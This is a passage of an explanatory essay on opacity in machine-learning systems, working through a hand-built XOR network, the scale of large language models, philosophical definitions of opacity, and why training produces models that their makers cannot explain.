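# Opacity in machine-learning systems: operating a system without being able to explain it

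## How a trained model is made and what its makers can see

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples. A person writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples closely enough, rather than writing the rules that turn an input into an output, as in ordinary programming. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that classify medical images are all made this way. Many of them work well, but nobody can fully explain how. This condition is usually called opacity, which roughly means that a person doesn't know the parts or steps that matter for understanding what a system produces. Beisbart (2026) observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system gives a certain output for a given input, or why some models do so well on new data.

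Training produces a model, which is a fixed formula together with the numbers that fill it in. Nearly all the systems in the news are neural networks, whose formula consists of many small units called neurons, which only loosely resemble brain cells. As Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Engineers often refer to weights and biases together as parameters,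 or just as weights.

### A network small enough to explain

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning (2016), gives a complete network that fits on three lines. It takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine numbers. Four are input weights, all equal to 1. The two hidden units have biases of 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Only four inputs are possible, so a reader can check all of them.

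| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows that the network works, and the nine numbers explain why. The unit h1 equals the number of inputs that are on. The unit h2 has a bias of −1, which cancels a single active input, so h2 stays at zero until both are on. When both are on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output weight of −2 on h2 cancels the contribution from h1.

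This account also lets us predict what the network would do with different numbers. If the −2 were −1, the last row would come out as 1 instead of 0, and the network would compute "at least one of the two". If it were 0, the network would output a count.

The hidden layer is necessary. Without one, the output would be a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant. Switching x2 on has to raise the output when x1 is off and lower it when x1 is on, and a single fixed weight cannot do both. The formula of this kind with the lowest average squared error outputs 0.5 every time.

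Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose these nine numbers by hand. Real networks get theirs by training on examples, called training data, which here would be the four inputs with their right answers. Training uses a procedure called gradient descent to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, such as the average of the squared errors. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

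Adjusting a single weight shows the mechanism. Suppose eight of the nine numbers are already right and the output weight on h2, called v, is −1. The network gets three inputs right and answers 1 instead of 0 on the fourth, so the loss is 1/4. Since h2 is zero except when both inputs are on, the loss as a function of v is (2 + v)²/4. Its slope is (2 + v)/2, or 0.5 at v = −1. The positive slope means that raising v would increase the loss, so the procedure lowers v, say by half the slope. This changes v to −1.25 and reduces the loss to about 0.14. The next step changes v to about −1.44 and reduces the loss to about 0.08. Further steps bring v closer to −2, and none of them uses the reason why −2 is the right number.

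In practice, training starts from small random weights and adjusts them all at once. As Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out, gradient descent would usually not arrive at whole numbers. It might just as well arrive at input weights of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, hidden biases of 0 and −0.4, output weights of 1.25 and −5, and an output bias of 0. That network gives the same answer as the original on every input. A person who saw these numbers without the explanation above could still work out what the network does, but it would take a while.

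With only four possible inputs, no examples are left over for testing. Any realistic task has more, so engineers keep some out of training as a test set. The score on the test set estimates how often the model will be right on new cases of the same kind, but a model can score very well while its makers have no idea how it gets its answers.

### From nine numbers to 2.8 trillion

Chatbots are built on language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. Training data are easy to make because the right answer at each point in a text is the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for completing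 tasks.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes under the name of its Kimi models, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model is a convenient example because its weights, and therefore its size, are public. Kimi (2026) announced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, but conceded that it still trailed the strongest proprietary models. Kimi's specification lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Most of the weights are in blocks called experts. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts, along with 2 that are always in use. Processing each token involves about 104 billion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the first stage of training K3's predecessor, a model with 1 trillion parameters, used 15.5 trillion tokens.

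The layers of such a model are more elaborate than the two in the small network, but they too are built from multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions. Scale affects whether a person can analyze the model the way the last few paragraphs analyzed the small network's nine numbers.

Testing a model on every input is impossible. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10^52 different texts of ten tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts texts of over a million. Reading its weights at one per second would take some 89,000 years, and would explain little because a weight means nothing on its own. The −2 made sense only alongside the numbers that determine when h2 is active, and those made sense only alongside the inputs. In a network with 93 layers, the inputs to most units are the activations of other units whose role is just as unclear.

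### What the makers know and do not know

The makers of a large network can read every number in it and describe the training procedure, but they cannot say what the learned numbers do. With a small network, they can do all three. Discussions of whether AI companies "understand" their models tend to conflate these abilities.

Anyone who has a model's weights has full access to its internals. They can print any weight and record the activation of every neuron while the model processes a sentence. They can also set one neuron to zero or turn another up, then run the same sentence again to see what changes. Neuroscientists have far less access to a living brain.

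Engineers also know how the model was trained. They choose the number of layers, the data, the loss and the method of descent, and they write the code that carries out the training. The Kimi Team, for instance, name the optimizer they used (a variant of gradient descent) and explain which training instability they modified it to prevent. But a description of the procedure doesn't describe the model it produces. The rule "move each weight against the slope of the loss" is complete and exact, yet someone could know it by heart without finding out that h2 detects the case where both inputs are on.

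A reader of the small network can explain in a sentence what the −2 is for, but Kimi K3's makers generally cannot explain a weight chosen at random from its fortieth layer. Researchers have explained some parts of some models, and their progress is discussed later.

A complete record of a model's arithmetic is available, but it is not yet an explanation of what the model does. People who hear that developers do not understand their models may wrongly picture sealed machinery, or engineers who build haphazardly and hope for the best. People who hear that a model is "just arithmetic", with every step known, may make the subtler mistake of concluding that an explanation must already exist and that the company has simply not published it.

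*Behind the Curtain*, by the journalists VandeHei and Allen (September 2026), reports that the people building AI systems admit they cannot fully control them "because they don't fully understand" them. That is the reporters' wording, and the developers they quote make narrower statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking whether models hold to their intended goals "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, the research that tries to explain trained models from the inside. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that no one fully understands the consequences of AI's growing capability. His remark is about AI's effects on the world, though people often cite remarks like it as admissions about the inner workings of models. Someone could say the same of a technology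 whose workings were perfectly clear. VandeHei and Allen also report that every frontier lab now has a team whose task is to find out what its own AI is doing, and the companies' spending on this work may be better evidence than either remark that they don't fully understand their models.

### What "black box" means, and to whom

The usual metaphor for this opacity is the black box, which fits some people's situation much better than others'. In engineering, a black box is a system known only by its inputs and outputs. Electrical engineers were treating circuits this way by the 1920s. The modern phrase came out of radar research in the Second World War, when the Radiation Laboratory at MIT housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. It then passed into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of the field, devoted a chapter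 of his 1956 textbook to black boxes. He describes an experimenter with a sealed device of unknown origin, fitted with switches and dials. By recording how the dials respond to the switches, the experimenter can learn to predict and even control the device without finding out what is inside.

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website is in that position, and so is a company that rents access to a model and builds a product on it. They can test the model as much as they like and learn a good deal from careful testing, but Ashby's contemporaries already knew that such testing has a limit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that indefinitely many internal arrangements of an electrical network can produce the same behaviour at its terminals. The two lists of nine numbers above are a small example. Both give the same output for every input, so no outside test could show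 which of the two was in the box.

Developers who hold a model's weights can inspect its insides, so when they call it a black box, they mean that they don't understand what they can see. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, contrasted black boxes with white ones, which people build to a known structural plan. A trained network doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its engineers chose the number of layers and the number of units in each, but training set the weights, and most of what the network does depends on them. Publishing the weights moves outside researchers from Ashby's position, in which they can observe only inputs and outputs, to the developer's. That is a real gain for research, but it doesn't help the developer understand the model.

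Sociologists of science use the term "black box" in another way. Bruno Latour, in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), described how people stop paying attention to the insides of a machine that runs well, so that "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". Few drivers think about fuel injection until the car fails to start. Users who get good answers from a language model day after day probably stop wondering where the answers come from, too. But people designed the parts of the machines Latour had in mind and argued about them, and a mechanic can go back to what they worked out when a car breaks down. When a language model goes wrong, its developers can go back to the weights, the training code and the logs, but they have no earlier explanation of what the weights do, because nobody needed one to build the model.

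## What it means to call a system opaque

Philosophers and social scientists have proposed definitions of opacity since 2004, and they disagree about whether the term covers both of the following cases. A customer who has been refused a credit card may call the bank's system opaque, though the bank could probably answer the customer's question in a minute. An engineer studying a language model may also call it opaque, but nobody can yet answer many of the engineer's questions.

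Four examples make the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score by multiplying five items on the application form by fixed weights and adding the results, but keeps the weights secret. Suppose also that a city allocates housing with a published decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Ten thousand of its branches end in a decision. The other two examples are a climate model to which programmers have added many local fixes over the years, and a language model with public weights, such as Kimi K3.

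### Opacity to a person at a time

Paul Humphreys brought the idea into philosophy while writing about computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how a modelled system changes. In 2004 he called simulations opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. In 2009 he gave a more general definition, which Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* describes as the most cited. A process is opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the ones that bear on knowledge of the process. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

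The 2009 version adds the person and the time. The nine-number network in the previous section stopped being opaque to most readers when they learned what h2 does, although none of its numbers had changed. The word "all" makes the definition strict. A single element the person doesn't know is enough to make a system opaque to them, and the definition doesn't allow for degrees of opacity.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) interprets Humphreys's "impossible" as practical impossibility, which depends on a person's limited time, money and computing power. The impossibility is therefore probably not permanent, since better tools can make some essentially opaque processes possible to understand. Greif also interprets essential opacity in terms of real-world constraints on whoever is trying to know. Humphreys even considered forms of computer-based science that AI systems could understand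 but people could not.

### Three reasons for not knowing

Humphreys' definition leaves open why X lacks the knowledge. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons: a company or state may keep a system secret, the people it affects may lack the technical skill to understand it, and the way machine learning works doesn't match the way people think. On the third, Burrell contrasts "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" with "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in Creel, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*). Training adjusts the weights only to lower the loss, whereas people reason with a few factors at a time and want each to mean something.

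These reasons call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy and education can supply skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. One example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites it as a black box to anyone without access to the company's property, although its documentation suggests it isn't too complex to understand. A defendant who wants to know how COMPAS works needs the company's cooperation more than a new scientific method.

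### Three things to know about a program

Creel deliberately leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and asks what skilled people with full access can still fail to know. The answer has three parts:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
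- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data.

A person can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. They knew the algorithm but had been wrong about how the code carried it out. On telescopes that fly on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data during a single run, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

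Creel's main example of missing functional transparency outside machine learning, patched climate models, comes from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who wrote about it in 2010. Such a model joins smaller models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Whenever modellers add a part, they have to adjust the rest, and some of the adjustments are kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory and don't represent anything. As kludges pile up, the program may no longer carry out the tidy algorithm in the model's description. Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that for some complex climate models, no method could establish how much each smaller model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole.

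Neural networks lack functional transparency for another reason. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. Engineers know the first, but even with a full trace of a network's arithmetic, they don't know the second.

### What a person needs to know for their role

Humphreys never spelled out which elements of a process are "relevant". Zednik proposes that an element is relevant if a person can cite it to explain the output or some other step. Which elements are relevant depends on the person's role. To illustrate this, Zednik applies a list of roles from the computer scientist Richard Tomsett and colleagues to a system that predicts whether loan applicants will repay.

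A bank teller who operates the system has to know what kind of data goes into the fields for income and date of birth, and which output is the risk estimate. The engineers who maintain it need to find and change the variables that link inputs to outputs, which may be single weights or patterns spread over many weights. A regulator's examiner has to establish whether the system complies with laws against discrimination. Applicants have another role, which Tomsett and colleagues call decision-subject.

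A complete list of weights might therefore be no help to most of these people. Zednik says that weights are the wrong kind of element for many of them. Explanations in terms of hardware, mathematics or goals can all be legitimate accounts of the same system, but a given person will usually find only one or two of them useful.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a problem for tying relevance to people's purposes: if relevance depended on what someone cares about, a process could never be opaque to a person who took no interest in its workings. Considering people's roles partly resolves this. If an examiner's job is to check for discrimination, the elements needed for that job stay relevant whether or not the examiner cares. This works less well for the general public, who have no assigned role and may not know what they ought to ask.

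### Shallow, standard and deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, starts from the demand for reasons. When a computer rejects a credit card application, the applicant wants a justification as well as a cause. Müller calls the opacity *shallow* if the institution could find out the reasons but the applicant can't, *standard* if the institution's own experts don't know them either, and *deep* if even the experts cannot possibly know what the system might do.

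Müller's argument for deep opacity concerns data, although the concept looks like Humphreys' essential opacity. Suppose a hospital wants to promise that a set of records is anonymous. A patient's nationality may reveal very little, unless the patient is the only person of that nationality in the area. Whether the records identify someone depends on which other records a future analyst combines them with and on methods that nobody has invented yet, so even experts who understood every line of today's software couldn't make the promise. This is a good argument about privacy, but it doesn't show that the workings of a trained network must stay unknown. Readers who see the phrase "deep opacity" without the argument could easily think it means that they must.

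### The four cases compared

The table applies each definition to the four examples. Some entries require a judgment, because the writers did not have these cases in mind.

| Definition | Secret credit score | Published tree | Patched climate model | Language model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys | Opaque to applicants, not to the bank | Opaque to people who have not read the branches they need | Opaque to everyone | Opaque to everyone |
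| Humphreys, essential form | No | No | Yes, if every calculation is relevant | Yes, if every calculation is relevant |
| Burrell | Secrecy | Lack of skill, for some readers | No clear match | Mismatch with human reasoning |
| Creel | Outside the scheme | All three kinds of transparency within reach | Algorithm uncertain, code hard to map | Single runs traceable, learned algorithm mostly unknown |
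| Zednik | Opaque to applicants, not to tellers | Opaque to an examiner looking for overall bias, not to someone checking one decision | Opaque to modellers tracing an error | Opaque to engineers tracing an error, not to users who only need to enter text |
| Müller | Shallow | None, once experts have studied it | Closest to standard | Standard, and deep as to what its data might reveal |

The definitions disagree most about the secret credit score. Burrell and Müller count it as opacity, and Humphreys' wording also covers it, but Creel excludes it. Müller and Creel have different purposes. Müller writes about data protection, where the complaint is entirely about what the applicant doesn't know, while Creel is concerned with scientists who already have the code.

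The two kinds of ignorance differ in what it takes to end them. The bank could end the applicant's by publishing its five weights. If it reported exact scores, outsiders might even work out the weights themselves by submitting five test applications, each with a different single item above zero. Publishing a language model's weights would disclose trillions of numbers but leave most of the engineer's questions unanswered. Herrera, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability*, attribute opacity in modern AI to the structure of complex models and not to any lack of disclosure. That seems right about the language model, but as a statement about AI in general it overlooks cases like the bank's, since companies also decline to disclose systems that people could understand. The two can also occur together, when a company keeps secret a model that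 its own engineers can't explain.

For the decision tree, the answer depends on whether the question is about one decision or the whole system. If the tree's ten thousand branches are balanced, each decision takes 13 or 14 yes-or-no questions, because 13 can separate 8,192 cases and 14 can separate 16,384. An applicant can check that many in a few minutes. Reading every branch at one a minute would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. That is tedious but possible, so the tree isn't essentially opaque to anyone who can read it.

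The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The tree passes this test easily. Creel replies that following one path doesn't make a whole model transparent, since that path might be unusually simple, such as one that leads straight to an error message. An examiner who suspects the city of disadvantaging single parents will learn little from a single path. Even after reading every branch, the examiner might not notice a pattern spread over six hundred of them, and so would also need some kind of map of the tree.

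The climate model fits poorly with two of the definitions. Burrell describes the mismatch as characteristic of machine learning, and Müller says that standard opacity is specific to it. Yet people wrote the climate model, nobody is hiding it, and its developers cannot fully account for what it does. Winsberg likewise said in 2018, in a passage that Doboszewski and Elder quote, that modellers do not always fully understand the features behind their models' successes and failures. Machine learning is therefore one source of opacity under full access, and probably now the most common, but human programming can also produce it.

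The language model is opaque to its makers under all five writers' definitions, though for different reasons. Humphreys' reason is that the makers don't know all the steps, Creel's is that they don't know the learned algorithm, and Burrell's is that the algorithm may not take a form that suits human reasoning. These reasons suggest different kinds of research. Recording the steps faster would help if the only problem were their number, but it would not turn the record into rules that a person could follow.

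### Does speed matter?

Humphreys described some opaque models as "too fast for humans to follow in detail". Creel objects that speed can't be what makes them opaque, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs.

Creel also considers how Humphreys might reply. Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent in principle if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step, so he may never have thought that people had to keep up in real time. But Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need some 3,300 years to check a single token. Slowing down such a process makes each step visible, but a person still can't grasp the whole because there are too many steps and they interact. Creel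 adds that a person who did get through every step might still not understand how the steps jointly produce the result.

Speed does matter to someone who has to act on an output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output "in a timely manner" for the person responsible for the decision. One of Creel's own examples shows why somebody might want a definition to include time. The detector at the Large Hadron Collider registers 600 million particle collisions each second, and software keeps about 100 of them and discards the rest. Physicists have considered using deep learning to make the selection. They could inspect the software at leisure, but they couldn't recover a collision it had discarded.

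In that example, though, the physicists lack a record, and they would be no better off with a slow program that deleted its data. Speed can keep a person from stepping in before a decision takes effect. This is a serious problem for oversight, but it can arise with a program that everyone understands, such as one that trades shares by a published rule. It seems better to leave speed out of the definition of opacity.

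Schliesser's emphasis on the responsible person is more useful. A reader of his post asked whether the definition also applied to cars, phones and refrigerators, since most people have no idea how those work. Schliesser answered that it depends on the circumstances, because this kind of opacity is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader suggested asking whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when a system fails. By that test a refrigerator is hardly opaque, because a repairer can work out why it failed even if its owner can't.

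### Does the definition capture what troubles people?

Beisbart argues that Humphreys' conclusion that simulations are opaque doesn't follow without a further account of what counts as a relevant element. If the elements of a simulation are large, such as the state of the model climate at the end of each year, there are few of them, and a scientist can know them all from the output, so the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are as small as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant, since scientists routinely use instruments without knowing such details.

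In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition of opacity. They treat a simulation as a long argument from assumptions to a result, which is opaque to people who can't survey all its steps. The idea comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for anyone to check by hand in a reasonable time. Under this definition every step is relevant, because a mistake in any of them could invalidate the result.

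Beisbart thinks this still leaves something out. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's calculations and has checked that they are correct. She knows that a variable v was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. But she may not know that v rose above 1 *because* it had been above 0.8 while two other variables were above 0.1. Nor can she necessarily say what would have happened if one of the calculations had gone wrong. The simulation passes Durán and Formanek's test, since Susan has surveyed all the steps, but she doesn't understand why it produced the result it did.

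Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. In one sense, scientists can know why the model gave that figure, because they know its starting state and equations and have evidence that the program solves the equations well enough. But they would find it extremely hard to infer how the figure would be affected if someone changed the way the model represents clouds. They could run the model again to get a new figure, but that would not explain why the new figure arose.

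Beisbart (2026, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*) collects complaints from working scientists, for instance that they struggle to predict a model's outputs, and asks whether opacity in Humphreys' sense explains them. He concludes that this kind of opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and causes part of the trouble, and that another part comes from the lack of informative higher-level descriptions of what the models do. The small network had such a description, "h2 detects the case where both inputs are on", which was more useful to a reader than a log of every multiplication would have been.

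A defender of Humphreys can answer that his account already covered higher-level descriptions. If the relevant elements are whatever a person can cite in an explanation, as Zednik proposes, then engineers who have no higher-level description of a network are missing relevant elements. Humphreys himself moved in this direction. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reports that Humphreys's later work attributes "representational opacity" to neural networks. What a network represents is implicit in its numbers and distributed over many of them, so finding out what any of it refers to takes further inference.

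The defence works, but it makes the definition depend almost entirely on the word "relevant". If that word means "relevant to understanding why the result came about", Humphreys and Beisbart nearly agree on what people need to know. Susan's ignorance also fits the definition, as long as the things to be known include how one step depends on another. Humphreys and Beisbart still differ over whose difficulty counts. Beisbart sets the standard by people of average ability, which suits a general claim about simulations. But by that standard the secret credit score is barely opaque, because almost anyone who saw the formula could follow it, and the fact that the applicant can't see it is ignored. Humphreys' definition takes the applicant's position into account because it refers to a particular person.

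### A working definition

From here on, *opacity* means that a person does not know the parts or steps of a process that matter for understanding its results. Opacity is relative to a person, so "the model is opaque" is incomplete until it is clear whether the model is opaque to a user, an examiner or the people who built it. The parts that matter include how steps depend on one another, and they may be patterns across many weights as well as single calculations. Unlike Humphreys' definition, this one allows degrees, because a person can know some of what matters but not the rest.

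Under this definition, secrecy is one cause of opacity. The harder cases are systems that remain opaque even to people with full access, including the developers. They may be unable to explain a model's outputs, or why training produced that model. The definition does not imply that an opaque system is unreliable, or settle whether people should trust it.

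## Why learning produces systems their makers cannot explain

*Prediction opacity* means not knowing why a finished model gives the outputs it does, and *learning opacity* means not knowing why training produced that model. The terms come from *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), where Stein and Raidl note that researchers have studied prediction opacity far more.

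In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge had drawn a similar distinction, between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. A year later Anders Søgaard distinguished cases where experts cannot say why a network gives a certain output for an input from cases where they cannot say how the training data led to its parameter values. Doboszewski and Elder call such distinctions related but not equivalent. Boge's "what", for example, concerns the patterns a network has picked up from its data. Learning opacity is broader than Søgaard's version because it also covers questions such as why one training run settles faster than another.

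People can know where a system's numbers came from without being able to follow how it reaches an output, or the reverse. A simple spam filter might store how often each of 100,000 words occurs in spam. Its classification of a long message is hard to follow, but anyone can explain that each number came from a program counting a word in spam. Conversely, if gradient descent had found the nine numbers of the small network that detects when exactly one input is on, a reader who knows what h2 does could explain every output without knowing how training arrived at those numbers.

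Learning opacity concerns what happens when a computer applies a training rule to billions of weights, many thousands of times. Some philosophers deny that training is opaque at all. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the procedure as transparent and points out that students in a first machine-learning class often program it themselves. This is true of the rule for a single step, but it doesn't address the effect of applying the rule at scale.

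### Three properties of training

Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time by a fixed rule. The state is the list of current weights, the rule is gradient descent, and the training data are the environment. They look in training for three properties that make natural systems such as the atmosphere hard to understand.

**Sensitivity to the starting weights.** The logistic map, a formula biologists use to model population sizes, shows how a small change in the starting point can lead to a very different result. One version replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Repeating this ten times turns 0.51 into 0.530 and 0.52 into 0.996.

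Networks start from random weights, and Stein and Raidl cite evidence that the recipe for drawing those weights affects how well a network learns. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio found in 2010 that recipes differing only in their settings could lead to test errors up to 12% apart. In a 2015 experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a network trained successfully with one recipe but not with another. Part of the reason is that some functions inside the units are nearly flat over part of their range. If a unit's input lands there, changing its weights hardly affects the output, so the slope of the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the weights. Engineers know this mechanism, but they often can't predict even roughly what a given recipe will do until they run it.

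This evidence is weaker than it looks, because changing the spread of millions of random numbers isn't obviously a small change. A better test is to alter a single weight, which researchers have since done, as described below.

In a system with feedback, the parts influence one another in a loop. Foxes reduce the number of rabbits, and a shortage of rabbits then limits the number of foxes. Training adjusts each weight against the slope of the error for that weight, but that slope depends on the other weights, so every adjustment changes the slopes that determine the next one.

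Two weights of the small network are enough to show this. Let u be the output weight on h1 and v the output weight on h2, and suppose the other seven numbers are right. The loss is then (2(u − 1)² + (2u + v)²)/4, and its slope with respect to v is (2u + v)/2. If u is 1 and v is −1, v moves down towards −2, as in the earlier example. But if u is 0.4, the slope is −0.1 and v moves up, away from −2. If each step changes a weight by half its slope, the first step takes v from −1 to −0.95 and u from 0.4 to 0.8. The change in u reverses the slope for v, so the next step takes v down to about −1.11. To explain how v changes, we therefore have to follow how u changes, which also depends on v.

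Stein and Raidl suggest that this loop may be one reason nobody has a manageable theory of how individual weights change in realistic networks. Researchers therefore train networks and generalize from what they observe. This exposes them to the usual weaknesses of experimental work, such as designing experiments that favour the result they want.

A trained network depends on its examples, as it must to learn anything from them, but it also depends on the order in which they are presented. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with easy cases such as squares and circles. They found that its performance on new shapes depended on when they switched to the harder ones.

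Stein and Raidl also cite a 2017 experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who altered one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The model trained on the altered image classified 16 of 30 test images differently. Koh and Liang had designed the alteration to do damage, so ordinary small errors in a dataset probably matter much less. Still, nobody could have predicted the effect by looking at the image.

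### Different weights, same function

Two training runs that start from different weights nearly always end with different weights, which means little by itself. Take the small network again, double the weights into h1 and halve the weight out of it. (The bias of h1 is 0, so doubling it changes nothing.) Then swap the two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2)

y = −2·h1 + 0.5·h2

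With one input on, h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, so y is 1. With both on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 4, so y is 0. The network computes the same function as before, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, and the order in which the output adds up its terms makes no difference. Any positive factor would work, and a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. Which of these versions training arrives at is arbitrary, like the order of columns in a spreadsheet.

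So researchers need a way to tell real differences from rearrangements. One method averages the weights of two trained networks and measures how much the loss increases. This increase is called a barrier. Averaging the original small network with the rearranged one gives outputs of 0, −1, −1 and about −2.6 for the four inputs, and the loss rises from 0 for each network to about 3.7. If we put the neurons back in matching order before averaging, the loss is only about 0.02. A barrier that nearly disappears after reordering suggests that the two networks were doing much the same thing.

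Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used this method on networks that classify small photographs. They made two copies of a network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order. Altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, and reordering the neurons did not reduce it. They concede that a better matching method might reduce it, but they also found that the copies differed in their internal activations. This is much better evidence of sensitivity to the starting weights than the comparison of recipes. The same alterations had far less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, so the extreme sensitivity is brief.

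### Equal scores, different functions

Training can also produce networks that do equally well on the test set but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the training and test examples never include the case where both inputs of the small network are on, and every number except v is already right. Then h2 is zero on every example, so the slope with respect to v is zero and v keeps its random starting value. The network gets a perfect test score whether v is −2, which makes it compute "exactly one input is on", or −1, which makes it compute "at least one input is on".

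The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition: for a given dataset, "there is often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured how much such models can differ in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. On ordinary test images, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was of little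 use in predicting how well it would classify pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two of the networks typically gave different answers about 16% of the time.

The differences can matter socially. D'Amour and colleagues also trained a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, again with many seeds, and tested whether it rated a sentence about a profession, such as "a doctor", as closer to one about a man or a woman. They compared these gender associations with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models that did about equally well on the task itself.

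Networks can even give the same answer while apparently using different evidence for it. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, then used several methods to score how much each input feature contributed to an answer. On tabular data, networks that gave the same answer generally overlapped least in their top features when the starting weights had varied. Apicella and colleagues do not treat such scores as proof of different inner workings.

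The question "why did it learn this?" is therefore incomplete, because the answer depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a classifier that gets ordinary images wrong, the data and the loss explain why training moved away from it. If it is an equally accurate classifier that copes better with pixelation, the data may not favour either, and the explanation is then the random seed, which caused the result but gives no reason to prefer it. This matters to someone whose loan application one model rejects but an equally accurate one would accept. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Emily Black and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability".

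### Two results that surprised researchers

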